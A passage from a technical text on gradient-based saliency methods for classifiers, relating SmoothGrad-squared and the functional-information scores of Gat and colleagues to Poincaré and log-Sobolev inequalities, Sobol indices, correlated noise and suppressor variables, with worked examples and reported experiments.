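For tiny changes, x2 accounts for most of the output's variance. Its share falls below x1's at a σ of about 0.0035, but SmoothGrad-squared, unlike SmoothGrad, ranks x2 first at every noise level.

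The bound can therefore show that a feature has a small impact, but not that it has a large one. If the bound is 0.01, the feature is involved in at most 1% of the variance. A bound of 12.5 is uninformative, because no share can exceed 1. Engineers therefore use these measures mainly for screening, which means finding inputs that they can safely ignore.

Lamboni and colleagues tested the bound on an artificial function with 20 inputs, of which only the first ten have any real influence. One of the other ten had a true index of 0.003 and a bound of 0.014, low enough to discard it. But the bound did not rank the influential inputs correctly. The third input had by far the largest bound, 7.981, and a true index of 0.165, while two inputs with much smaller bounds had larger true indices.

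A large score can even result from the scale used to record the data. In *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018) take x1 + x2 with standard normal features and replace each feature by its percentile. The model's outputs stay the same and each total index is still 1/2, but the average squared derivative becomes infinite because the normal value rises more and more steeply as the percentile approaches 0 or 100.

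### When a small score is safe

The certificate for small scores also requires that the function have no jumps. The lender's label does jump, and its average squared derivative is zero even though the label varies with income. ReLU networks meet this condition because their outputs have corners but no jumps.

The distribution must not have gaps either. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a feature that is uniform on the two intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap between them. Its derivative is then zero wherever inputs occur, but the function's variance is 1/4, so no constant C works for such a distribution. Gaussian noise has no gaps, so SmoothGrad-squared avoids this problem.

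Finally, the certificate applies to the true average, which SmoothGrad-squared only estimates from a limited number of noisy copies. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.0001 around the mean of a standard normal feature. The true average squared derivative is very large, but 50 noisy copies have only about a 0.2% chance of including one on the slope, so the estimate will almost always be close to zero.

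### Better constants

Some of the looseness comes from the constant C, not the derivatives. Lamboni and colleagues used a formula for C that is valid for many distributions but often gives a value several times too large. Roustant and colleagues showed how to compute the smallest valid constant numerically. They also found that one of the earlier results was missing a factor of 2π, so a bound given as 0.198 should have been 1.244. The wrong value seemed to limit an input to a fifth of the variance, but the correct bound is above 1 and so sets no limit.

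They tested the new constants on Mascaret, a program engineers use to calculate water levels in floods. The test used 20,000 simulated floods on a stretch of the river Vienne in France, with 37 uncertain inputs. An earlier study had used the bounds to rule out 32 of the inputs, and the table covers the other five.

| Input | Average squared derivative | Total index | Bound, general constant | Bound, smallest constant |
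|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, river profile 11 | 0.0057 | 0.456 | not reported | 0.625 |
| Slope, river profile 11 | 0.109 | 0.293 | 1.844 | 0.288 |
| Discharge | 0.000036 | 0.239 | 1.504 | 0.235 |
| Friction, river profile 12 | 0.00027 | 0.016 | not reported | 0.029 |
| Slope, river profile 12 | 0.0066 | 0.015 | 0.116 | 0.017 |

With the smallest constants, the bounds are close enough to the true indices to serve as estimates, and they put the three influential inputs in the right order. Two of the bounds lie slightly below the true index, which Roustant and colleagues attribute to sampling error. This accuracy depends on the water level responding fairly smoothly to its inputs, and a trained classifier's output may fluctuate far more as its inputs change.

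SmoothGrad-squared resembles the first column, which ranks the discharge last even though the discharge takes part in 24% of the variance. The discharge varies by about 50 units and the slopes by about 1, so a one-unit change is small for the discharge. The constant C, which is 2,441 for the discharge and 0.976 for the slopes, corrects for this, but SmoothGrad-squared with the same σ for every feature does not. If the features have different units, each needs noise that matches its own spread, and its score has to be multiplied by the square of that spread.

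### Weights and lower bounds

Another improvement is to count derivatives more in some places than in others. A weighted Poincaré inequality replaces E[g′(x)²] by E[w(x)·g′(x)²], where w is a chosen positive function. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, tested several weights on the sum x1 + x2² + x3³ + x4⁴ + x5⁵, with each feature uniform between 0 and 1. One can work out the results for x5 by hand. Its true index is 0.163, but the unweighted bound is 0.728. The derivative of x5⁵ is largest near 1, where little of the feature's range remains, so its steepest part adds less to the variance than the square suggests. With the weight

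w(x) = ½·x·(1 − x),

which falls to zero at both ends, the bound drops to 0.294. A weight built from the shape of x5⁵ itself makes the bound exact. In practice nobody knows this shape in advance, so Heredia and colleagues estimated it from 150 samples, and this gave the most accurate bounds of those they tried.

Their method requires a main effect that always rises or always falls. When they applied it to the yearly cost of maintaining a dyke, the cost first fell and then rose with the dyke's height, and the bound for the height stayed loose. The ripple has the same problem because it rises and falls many more times. With normal features, the weight designed for linear effects is constant, so the bound for x2 remains 12.5.

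An exact formula for the variance explains why no choice of weight is likely to fix this. Lamboni (2019), in *Integral equalities and inequalities*, expresses the variance of a function of one feature through its derivatives at pairs of points:

Var(g) = ∬ g′(x)·g′(y)·[F(min(x, y)) − F(x)·F(y)] dx dy,

where F(x) is the probability of a value of at most x. The product g′(x)·g′(y) is negative if the function rises at one point and falls at the other, so the climbs and descents of a ripple cancel. Squared derivatives are never negative and cannot cancel.

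Averages that keep the sign can show that a feature does matter. For Gaussian noise, the SmoothGrad score times σ² is the covariance between feature i and the output. Only the main effect of xᵢ contributes to this covariance, and the square of a covariance is never larger than the product of the two variances. Together with the upper bound, this gives

σ²·(SGᵢ)² / Var(f) ≤ Tᵢ ≤ σ²·SG²ᵢ / Var(f).

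The two bounds differ by σ² times the VarGrad score, divided by the variance of the output. So where the VarGrad score is small, SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-squared together determine the feature's share of the variance. VarGrad's inventors did not claim this use for it.

For the rippled function with standard normal features, the lower bound is practically 0 for x2 and 0.9999875 for x1. Variance from the main effect of x1 cannot involve x2, so the bound for x1 leaves at most 0.0000125 for x2, which is the true value. Estimates from noisy copies would be less precise, but even with an error of 1%, the upper bound for x2 would fall from 12.5 to about 0.01.

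Further terms can raise the lower bound. *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (2019) develops such bounds by writing the function as a sum of fixed building blocks whose variances add up, so leaving out blocks can only lower the total. Heredia and colleagues computed the size of each block from derivatives and added weights. With only a few blocks, they came close to the true index for the dyke's height, where their upper bound had failed. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) reports that lower and upper bounds together give a good practical estimate in most cases.

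### Correlated features

Everything so far has assumed independent features. Suppose instead that x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and let f = x1 + x2. The variance of f is 1 + 1 + 2·0.9 = 3.8. The features' own variances account for 2 of this, and the other 1.8 comes from their covariance, so it can't be attributed to either feature alone. With a correlation of −0.9, the variance of f is only 0.2, less than the variance of either feature. As fractions of the variance of f, the features' own variances are then 5 each, and the covariance term is −9.

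Heredia (2026), in *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions*, deals with this by grouping correlated features into blocks that are independent of one another. Each block gets one total index, and a Poincaré inequality for several features bounds it. For a block of normal features with covariance matrix Σ, the bound is

T_block ≤ E[ ∇fᵀ Σ ∇f ] / Var(f),

where ∇f contains only the derivatives for that block. With f = x1 + x2 and a correlation of 0.9, the numerator is 3.8 and the bound is exactly 1, as it should be.

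Heredia tested block bounds on a flood model whose eight inputs include three correlated pairs, using 80 samples at a time. For one common type of dependence, the weighted bounds improved on the unweighted ones for every block and were accurate except for the dyke's height in the cost output. For a second type, the bounds for river flow and friction were also too loose.

A block bound does not show how much each pixel in the block contributes. In a photograph, nearly every pixel is correlated with its neighbours, so the whole image might form one block with an index of 1. SmoothGrad-squared avoids this problem because it adds independent noise to each pixel. But its index describes how the network responds to noisy copies of an image, which may differ from how it responds to the variation among real photographs.

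### The average gradient outer product

One can also average squared derivatives over real data. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

G = average over the training inputs of ∇f·∇fᵀ.

The diagonal entries of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) are the average squared partial derivatives, and its other entries are average products of the derivatives for two features. Researchers studying how neural networks learn have linked this matrix to the weights that training produces. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) proposed using its diagonal as a saliency map. The map is the same for every image, so it takes no computation after training. A second version multiplies each image's gradient by the square root of the diagonal.

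Katakam tested both on 8-by-8-pixel images in which a known shape of four pixels determines the class. The table shows how well each map overlapped with the shape, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Diagonal of G | Gradient × root of diagonal | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape brightens fixed pixels | 0.235 | 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Shape multiplies the background | 0.337 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
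| Shape moves and rotates | 0.080 | 0.233 | 0.540 | 0.061 |

The diagonal does well when the shape is always in the same place and hardly better than chance when the shape moves, as expected of a map that doesn't depend on the individual image. On a fourth task, in which the class depends on a combination of pixels, every method failed. On larger rendered scenes, the diagonal scored 0.149, which Katakam reports as 37% better than integrated gradients. But a random map scored 0.130 and SmoothGrad scored 0.179, so this is weak evidence for the method.

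The variance bound does not apply to these maps because pixels in training images are correlated. If the data are normal with covariance Σ, the bound is E[∇fᵀ Σ ∇f], which is the sum of every entry of G multiplied by the matching entry of Σ, including the off-diagonal entries. For example, if f = x1 − x2 and the two features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the diagonal of G is (1, 1), which alone would give a bound of 2. The off-diagonal entries of −1 reduce the bound to 0.2, which is the true variance of f.

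A training set is also a finite set of separate points, so a confident network can have tiny gradients at every training image and still change its output completely between one image and the next. Even a small entry on the diagonal of G therefore does not guarantee that the output varies little, unless something is also known about the network's behavior between the training images.

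## Gradients and the functional entropy of the output

Functional entropy, like variance, measures how much a classifier's output changes under noise. Squared gradients bound it from above, much as they bound the variance in the Poincaré inequality. Gat and colleagues divided this bound among the features to get a score for each, and they allowed the noise to have the same correlations as the data.

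### What functional entropy measures

Let f be the probability that a classifier gives to one class, and let z be a noisy copy of the input x, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on x. The functional entropy of f is

Ent(f) = E[ f(z)·ln f(z) ] − E[f(z)]·ln E[f(z)],

where E is the average over the noise. It is zero if f is constant and positive otherwise. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.6 on half of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the other half. The functional entropy is then 0.010. With 0.9 and 0.1 instead, it is 0.184.

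Functional entropy is defined only for non-negative functions, so it applies to probabilities but not to logits. This is an advantage because adding the same function to every logit leaves the functional entropy unchanged.

Gat and colleagues interpret the quantity as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of difference between two distributions that appeared earlier in connection with language models. Let p(z) be the density of the noisy copies. If the average of f is 1, then p(z)·f(z) is also a probability density, and Ent(f) is its KL divergence from p. They assume an average of 1 for clarity, but a class probability can have that average only if it equals 1 everywhere, and then the entropy is zero. The general formula is

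Ent(f) = E[f] · KL(q, p), with q(z) = p(z)·f(z) / E[f].

If the classifier labels each noisy copy at random according to its probabilities, q is the density of the copies labelled "cat". In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, a copy has a 0.5 probability of coming from the first half, which rises to 0.9 once we learn that its label was "cat". The KL divergence for this change is 0.368, and multiplying it by the average probability of "cat", 0.5, gives the entropy of 0.184.

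The functional entropies of all the classes sum to the mutual information between the noisy copy and the randomly chosen label, which is Shannon's measure of how much information one carries about the other. Functional entropy is therefore a reasonable measure of how strongly the output responds to the input. But it is a single number for the whole input. Gat and colleagues write that a high divergence signifies highly important features, but the definition does not identify which features these are.

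### The log-Sobolev inequality

Gradients enter through the functional Fisher information,

I(f) = E[ ‖∇f(z)‖² / f(z) ].

The log-Sobolev inequality states that for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, independent across features,

Ent(f) ≤ ½·I(f).

For noise with standard deviation σ, the right-hand side is multiplied by σ².

For an exponential function the two sides are equal. Let f(z) = exp(z), where z has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(z) is A = exp(σ²/2), so ln A = σ²/2. By Stein's lemma, the average of z·exp(z) is σ²·A. Since ln f(z) = z,

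Ent(f) = σ²·A − A·σ²/2 = σ²·A/2.

The derivative of f = exp(z) is exp(z), so the squared derivative divided by f is exp(z), which averages to A. The bound is therefore σ²·A/2 as well.

Gat and colleagues do the same check and consider the equality desirable because the softmax is built from exponentials. But a softmax probability behaves like an exponential only when the class is unlikely. It flattens out as it approaches 1, and people usually want an explanation for the class with the highest probability.

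Another approximation covers that case better. If f stays close to its average over the noise, expanding the logarithm gives

Ent(f) ≈ Var(f) / (2·E[f]).

The log-Sobolev inequality then becomes the Poincaré inequality of the previous section. *Principal feature detection via ϕ-Sobolev inequalities* (Li, Marzouk and Zahm, 2023) treats the two as members of one family of inequalities, each suited to a different measure of distance between distributions. For a classifier whose output fluctuates only slightly under the noise, using entropy instead of variance makes little difference.

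The approximation also shows that scores for different classes are on different scales. The loan applicant's probabilities of repaying and not repaying add up to 1, so they have the same variance. But under slight noise, the entropy for "will not repay" is about 148 times as large as the entropy for "will repay", because its average probability is about 148 times smaller. The features rank in the same order for both classes.

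Gat and colleagues use the bound because they consider the entropy itself hard to estimate, since it contains the logarithm of an average that can only be estimated by sampling. This seems too pessimistic for a single input. One can run the classifier on n noisy copies and put the sample averages into the definition. When f varies moderately, the result is too low by a fraction of about 1/n, which is 2% for 50 copies. Sampling works badly if the class is likely only on rare copies, but then it also works badly for the Fisher information. The better argument for the bound is that, as with the Sobol indices, estimating a separate value for every pixel would take far more computation than a gradient.

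### Noise with the covariance of the data

Independent noise changes each pixel without regard to its neighbours, so it produces images unlike any photograph. Gat and colleagues therefore draw the noisy copies from a Gaussian distribution with mean x and a covariance matrix S estimated from examples of the class they want to explain. Their main theorem extends the inequality to this case:

Ent(f) ≤ ½ · E[ ∇fᵀ S ∇f / f ].

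The proof is a change of variables. Let √S be the symmetric matrix whose square is S, let z be standard normal noise with mean zero, and define

g(z) = f(x + √S·z).

The vector x + √S·z has mean x and covariance S, so g under standard noise takes the same values, with the same probabilities, as f under the correlated noise. The two functions have the same functional entropy. By the chain rule ∇g = √S·∇f, and so

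‖∇g‖² = ∇fᵀ·√S·√S·∇f = ∇fᵀ S ∇f.

Applying the standard inequality to g gives the theorem. The published proof substitutes √S·(x + z), which centres the noise in the wrong place, but the result is correct.

The inequality was already known, and Gat and colleagues added its use for explaining classifiers. Zahm, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems*, state it in terms of the square root of f for Gaussian distributions with any invertible covariance matrix, and derive it from an older theorem by Bakry and Émery.

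### Scores for features and groups of features

The expression ∇fᵀ S ∇f is a sum with one term per feature. Gat and colleagues take each term as the contribution of its feature:

scoreᵢ = E[ (S∇f)ᵢ · (∇f)ᵢ / f ].

The factor (S∇f)ᵢ is a sum of all the partial derivatives, each weighted by its feature's covariance with feature i. A pixel therefore gets a high score if its own derivative is large and the derivatives of the pixels positively correlated with it have the same sign. A feature the classifier ignores always scores zero, because its own derivative is zero.

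When the noise is independent, the score reduces to E[ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² / f ], which Gat and colleagues give on their conference slides. This is SmoothGrad-squared with each noisy copy weighted by 1/f.

The paper's printed formula for correlated noise omits the division by f. Its scores add up to E[ ∇fᵀ S ∇f ], the bound on the variance of f from the previous section. As printed, the formula divides up a Poincaré bound and has no particular connection with entropy. The omission may matter little in practice, because f varied little under the noise in the experiments.

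A covariance matrix for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 22.7 billion entries. To save memory, Gat and colleagues used one matrix for all three colour channels and, for text, one matrix for every word position. They also suggest adding a little noise to the diagonal if the covariance matrix S cannot be inverted, as happens when a pixel is black in every training image.

Sometimes only part of the input is of interest, such as the stomach in a scan of the whole body. Divide the features into a group A to be explained and the rest, B, and divide S into the corresponding blocks. If the features in B keep their actual values, the features in A still have a Gaussian distribution. It is centred on their actual values and has the covariance

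S_AA − S_AB · S_BB⁻¹ · S_BA.

The subtracted part is the variation in A that B predicts. Suppose income and debt each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With debt fixed, the variance of income falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Sampling from this conditional distribution avoids combinations that are implausible given the data, such as a very high income with unchanged debt.

The conditional distribution is Gaussian, so the log-Sobolev inequality applies to it and bounds the entropy that comes from varying A while B stays fixed. Averaged over B, this gives a bound on the average entropy from varying A. Gat and colleagues also state that it gives a bound on the entropy of f under noise in all the features, but this is false if the bound uses only the derivatives for A. A function that depends only on B has a zero derivative for every feature in A, but its entropy is positive. Their proof keeps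 the full gradient and the full matrix S, so it proves the main theorem again and gives no result specific to A.

### The experiments of 2022

Gat and colleagues compared their scores with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad on three small models. One convolutional network recognised 35 spoken words with 73% accuracy, and another classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with 68% accuracy. The third model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. It classified film reviews as positive or negative with 78% accuracy.

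A deletion test masked the features with the lowest scores first, in steps from 10% to 90% of the input, replacing them with black pixels, silence or an unknown-word token. Post-hoc accuracy is how often the model was still right at each step, and post-hoc consistency is how often it still gave its original answer, right or wrong. The area under each curve summarises the results across the steps, and a higher value is better. Consistency is better suited to studying the classifier's decision, since an explanation of a wrong decision should find the features behind the mistake.

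| Measure | Method | Audio | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | SmoothGrad | 47.22 | 53.83 | 73.89 |
| Consistency | SmoothGrad-squared | 39.40 | 58.35 | 76.26 |
| Consistency | VarGrad | 49.19 | 64.97 | 71.88 |
| Consistency | Functional information | 76.28 | 65.06 | 79.36 |
| Accuracy, true label explained | SmoothGrad | 37.55 | 46.85 | 62.45 |
| Accuracy, true label explained | SmoothGrad-squared | 34.11 | 54.35 | 64.19 |
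| Accuracy, true label explained | VarGrad | 39.95 | 47.47 | 66.30 |
| Accuracy, true label explained | Functional information | 51.70 | 57.36 | 65.72 |

Consistency on audio is 27 points higher than with VarGrad. On images the two methods are nearly tied, and on text VarGrad is slightly better at keeping the model accurate when the scores explain the true label. The paper gives no error bars, so gaps of a point or less mean little. The experiments used one model for each kind of data, and none was accurate by 2022 standards.

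Most of the improvement probably comes from the covariance matrix. On images, the ranking by functional information without the covariance correlated 0.95 on average with the ranking by SmoothGrad-squared, and the deletion results were about the same. With the covariance, the correlation fell to 0.13. Dividing by f, which distinguishes Fisher information from an average squared derivative, hardly changed the ranking. The experiments therefore support using correlations but give only weak evidence for using entropy.

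There are also less favourable explanations for the effect of the covariance. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so multiplying the gradient by S blurs it. A blurred map masks whole patches instead of scattered dots, and a network may tolerate that better whatever the patches contain. Gat and colleagues did not compare their method with a simple blur. S also comes from examples of the class being explained, so it adds information about the class that the network may never have learned. The maps for "zebra" and "horse" on the same photograph could differ because the covariance matrices differ. The paper reports no test with random weights, which would have shown how much each map depends on the network.

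The maps for photographs with two animals looked convincing. The map for "lion" emphasised the mouth, and the map for "giraffe" emphasised the neck. In a recording of the word "right" followed by "cat", the scores for each word were high in the half where it was spoken. The earlier warnings about pleasing maps apply to these examples.

The method failed on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Gat and colleagues compared four architectures on film reviews. For a convolutional network, the scores highlighted a few relevant words. For the transformer, the words' scores differed only in the fifth significant digit. SmoothGrad failed in the same way. Gat and colleagues suspect that attention connects the words too tightly to separate their effects, but they did not test this.

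### From a bound on the total to a score for each feature

The theorem bounds the entropy of f under noise in all the features, and the scores are parts of the bound. Dividing an upper bound into parts does not divide the entropy into the same parts. The rippled function makes the difference easy to see. Let

F(x1, x2) = exp(2·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2)),

with standard normal noise around the origin. F can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. However, multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its entropy and its bound by the same constant. Multiplied by exp(−20), F is very close to the probability of an unlikely class over the noisy copies that matter.

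F is the product of a function of x1 and a function of x2. For independent features, the ratio of the product's entropy to its mean is the sum of the same ratios for the two factors. For the exponential of 2·x1, the ratio is half the variance of 2·x1, or 2. For the ripple, it is about half the ripple's variance, or 0.000025. The bound uses the squared gradient of F divided by F, which is F·(4 + 100·cos²(1000·x2)). The squared cosine averages about 1/2.

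| Divided by the mean of F | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 2 | 0.000025 | 2.000025 |
| Bound: half the Fisher information | 2 | 25 | 27 |

The inequality holds, since 2 is less than 27. But x2 accounts for more than 90% of the bound and only about one part in 80,000 of the entropy.

Individual scores still have a meaning if the noise is independent. Hold all the features except xᵢ fixed, take the functional entropy of f as a function of xᵢ alone, and average the result over the other features. Call this average Hᵢ. It plays the same role for entropy as the total Sobol index does for variance. Applying the one-dimensional inequality before averaging gives

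Hᵢ ≤ ½ · E[ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² / f ].

So half of each independent-noise score is an upper bound on a well-defined quantity for its feature. Gat and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from a theorem by Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp detection of low-dimensional structure in probability measures*, about the error from ignoring some directions of a space. Choosing the axis of feature i as the only direction to ignore yields the bound above. The same theorem gives a lower bound, which Stein's lemma turns into an expression with the SmoothGrad score:

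(SGᵢ)² / (2·E[f]) ≤ Hᵢ.

For x1 in the example, both bounds equal twice the mean. For x2, they are practically 0 and 25. As with the variance, the large upper bound does not show that x2 matters.

The Hᵢ add up to at least the entropy of f, a property known as tensorization. Their sum is larger when features interact, because an interaction counts towards each feature involved. The scores do not divide the entropy among the features, because the Hᵢ overlap and each score may be far above its Hᵢ.

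The failure can also occur without an artificial ripple. Li and colleagues considered approximating a two-dimensional banana-shaped distribution by changing a standard normal distribution along only one direction. They computed the true error for every direction and found that the one selected using the log-Sobolev bound gave nearly the largest error.

A sharper inequality, which takes account of the number of dimensions, picked the best direction. It also applies to single features and needs few additional calculations. Measure each feature's displacement in standard deviations of the noise, and weight every noisy copy by f. Let Mᵢ be the weighted average of the squared displacement of feature i, and Jᵢ the weighted average of the squared derivative of ln f. Then

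Hᵢ / E[f] ≤ ½ · [ Mᵢ − 1 + ln(Jᵢ + 2 − Mᵢ) ].

The old bound is ½·Jᵢ, so the improvement comes from the logarithm. For x1, J is 4 and M is 5, and the bound stays at exactly 2. For x2, J is 50 and M is 1, and the bound drops from 25 to 1.97. The two features are now in the right order, but only by a small margin, and the bound for x2 is still almost 80,000 times too large.

How often such bounds rank features correctly depends on the functions. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) tested a derivative-based bound on a different quantity, differential entropy, which describes how spread out the output's distribution is. The bound ranked the inputs in the same order as the entropy-based index for about three quarters of 1,000 random functions. It was tight for functions that only rise or only fall.

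The direction of the inequality also matters in training, because raising an upper bound on the functional entropy doesn't guarantee that the entropy rises. Gat and others had earlier used functional entropy in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers* (2020) to stop a classifier that receives several kinds of data, such as images and text, from relying on only one. They maximised the Fisher information for each kind as a proxy for its functional entropy. *Reducing Unimodal Bias in Multi-Modal Semantic Segmentation with Multi-Scale Functional Entropy Regularization* (2025) adapts this to networks that label every pixel of a scene from cameras, depth sensors and laser scanners. But a network could increase its Fisher information without much increase in entropy, by adding a ripple to its output that barely uses the neglected sensor. Whether trained networks do so is an empirical question,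 and good results in training would not validate the scores as explanations.

### Negative scores under correlated noise

With correlated noise, the terms that Gat and colleagues use as scores can be negative. Return to the loan applicant, and suppose that income and debt both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The gradient of her probability of repaying is always a positive multiple of (3, −0.5). Up to a common positive factor, the scores are therefore

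income: (3·1 − 0.5·0.9) · 3 = 7.65,
debt: (3·0.9 − 0.5·1) · (−0.5) = −1.1.

The sum, 6.55, correctly equals the variance of the lender's linear score. But entropy is never negative, so −1.1 cannot be an upper bound on the entropy that comes from debt.

The sign of debt's score depends on whether debt's effect reinforces or offsets that of the features correlated with it, not on whether debt lowers the probability of repaying. If debt and income had a correlation of −0.9, debt's score would be (−2.7 − 0.5)·(−0.5) = 1.6, although the classifier uses debt in the same way as before. At a correlation of 1/6, debt's score would be zero, even though the classifier still uses it. A suppressor variable, a feature that helps only by cancelling noise in another, can also score zero while being used.

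One could take absolute values or rank the negative scores last, but the theorem doesn't justify either choice. It also doesn't require dividing the total this way. The product S₁₂·(∂f/∂x1)·(∂f/∂x2) occurs twice in ∇fᵀ S ∇f. The score assigns one copy to each feature, but giving both to income would also preserve the total. Axioms settle the same problem of dividing credit for integrated gradients, but Gat and colleagues offer none for their split.

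### Guarantees for ignoring features

Zahm and colleagues use the same inequality for a different purpose, for which they need an upper bound. They study Bayesian inference with many unknowns, such as the properties of a material at thousands of points. A prior distribution describes what is known beforehand. Multiplying it by a likelihood function f, which measures how well each possibility fits the measurements, and then rescaling gives the posterior distribution. The measurements often provide information about only a few combinations of the unknowns. Ignoring the rest makes the calculation much easier and is acceptable if the error is small.

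The best way to ignore a direction, in terms of KL divergence, is to replace f by its average along that direction. Zahm and colleagues prove that for a standard normal prior, the resulting error is at most half the sum of the terms

E[ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² / f ] / E[f]

over the ignored directions. If the directions are single features, these terms are the independent-noise scores of Gat and colleagues divided by the mean of f, published four years earlier. The scores of ignored features may be added up because the theorem covers ignoring them all together.

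For a classifier, this bounds the average effect of noise in a group of pixels on the class probability. Suppose the sky in a photograph fills 40,000 pixels, and half the sum of their terms is 0.01. Replacing the class probability by its average over noise in the sky then produces a KL divergence of at most 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the class probability differs from its mean by at most 14% of that mean, on average. This supports treating the sky as unimportant under that noise, but the bound does not cover painting the sky black, as in the deletion test, because a black sky may be far from any of the noisy copies.

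Zahm and colleagues also choose the directions to make the bound as small as possible. They form the matrix of average products of the derivatives of ln f, weighting each point by f, and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The error is at most half the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. In an example with f = exp(−½·xᵀAx), where the eigenvalues of the matrix A are α1, α2 and so on, they could compare the bound with the true error. For each ignored direction,

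true error = ½·[ ln(1 + α) − α/(1 + α) ], bound = ½·α²/(1 + α).

With α = 0.1, the bound is 0.0045 and the error is 0.0022, so the bound is about twice the error. With α = 10, the bound is six times the error. The bound is therefore most accurate for directions that one would want to ignore.

An eigenvector can involve every pixel, so this procedure does not produce a saliency map. *Continuous Gaussian mixture solution for linear Bayesian inversion* (2024) is closer to attribution because it keeps or drops individual coordinates, and it computes a bound on the error. Both guarantees require the true averages, but users have only samples. Zahm and colleagues prove that, if extreme gradients are rare enough, a number of samples proportional to the rank of the matrix is enough. That rank could be very large for a photograph, although they report that far fewer samples worked in practice.

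Their theorem covers correlated Gaussian distributions as well, and it shows which score has a guarantee in that case. The error from ignoring feature i is at most

½ · vᵢ · E[ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² / f ] / E[f],

where vᵢ is the variance of xᵢ when all the other features are fixed. The formula contains only a squared derivative, so it cannot be negative. For the loan applicant with a correlation of 0.9, vᵢ is 0.19 for both features.

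| Score, up to a common factor in each row | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 9 | 0.25 |
| Correlated noise, formula of Gat and colleagues | 7.65 | −1.1 |
| Correlated noise, other feature fixed | 1.71 | 0.0475 |

The last row shows the scores from Gat and colleagues' conditional sampling when it is applied to one feature at a time and averaged over the values of the other feature. Their comparison of methods did not include this version. The large changes in ranking and the gains on audio came with the products of different features' derivatives, and neither theorem gives those products a meaning for single features.

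Conditional scores can understate the importance of image regions. If two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.999, fixing one leaves the other with only 0.2% of its variance, so both get scores close to zero even if the classifier depends heavily on the pair. The low scores are correct in the sense that either pixel can be ignored as long as the other remains. Testing whether the classifier needs the region requires treating its pixels as a group.

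## Impact on the model's output versus association with the true label

The scores discussed so far describe how a classifier's output responds to its inputs, but people often read them as facts about something else. A doctor who sees that a diagnostic classifier gives age a high score may conclude that age is linked to the disease, or even that it causes it. At least three questions are in play:

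- The model question: does the output change if this feature's value changes in the input and all the other values stay the same?
- The data question: is the feature statistically associated with the true label, so that knowing this feature alone changes the label's probability?
- The world question: would changing the feature in reality change the outcome?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which the answers differ. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good classifier corrects each reading for the patient's age. A typing error in the age would therefore change the output, although age alone does not help predict the disease. If the patient actually grows older, blood pressure also rises and the correction cancels the rise, so neither the disease nor the output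 changes. For a symptom, the answers to the data and world questions differ, because the symptom is associated with the disease but relieving it may not change the disease.

In the blood pressure example, age is a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of the label but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

### A useful feature that is independent of the label

In 2014 Haufe and others introduced a problem with two features that isolates this effect. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores that common explanation methods give on it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

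x1 = y + e1, x2 = e2,

where e1 and e2 are Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent of y. Let their variances be 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation 0.8.

Guessing the label from the sign of x1 is right 87% of the time. Guessing from x2 alone is right half the time, like tossing a coin. But x2 reveals a lot about the noise in x1. Given x2, the best estimate of e1 is 0.8·√(0.8/0.5)·x2, or 1.012·x2, and subtracting it gives

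x1 − 1.012·x2 = y + r,

where the remaining noise r has a variance of 0.8·(1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. The sign of this difference is right 97% of the time, and no other classifier does better. Scaled so that the weights have length 1, the best decision function is

f(x1, x2) = 0.703·x1 − 0.711·x2.

The classifier's gradient is (0.703, −0.711), so x2, which is independent of the label, gets a slightly larger score in absolute value than x1, which carries all the information about the label. The ratio of the two weights is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, and it has no upper limit because the noise in x1 can be arbitrarily large compared with the noise in x2.

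The remaining noise r is statistically independent of x2, so the output is too, even though x2 has the larger weight in its formula. Inputs with a high x2 tend to have a high x1 as well, and on average the two terms cancel. Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

### The statistical association property

An attribution method has the statistical association property if a non-zero score always indicates that the feature is associated with the label. For scores estimated from data, "non-zero" means significantly different from zero. A method with this property may still give zero to an associated feature, and even a method that scored every feature zero would have the property. Haufe and colleagues present it as necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of explanations.

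The gradient fails this test because x2 has a non-zero weight. LIME fits a linear function to one that is already linear, so its scores are proportional to the same weights. The table gives the scores of four methods for the input (2, 1), where the output is 0.69.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 1.41 | −0.71 |
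| Shapley value, conditional | 0.82 | −0.13 |

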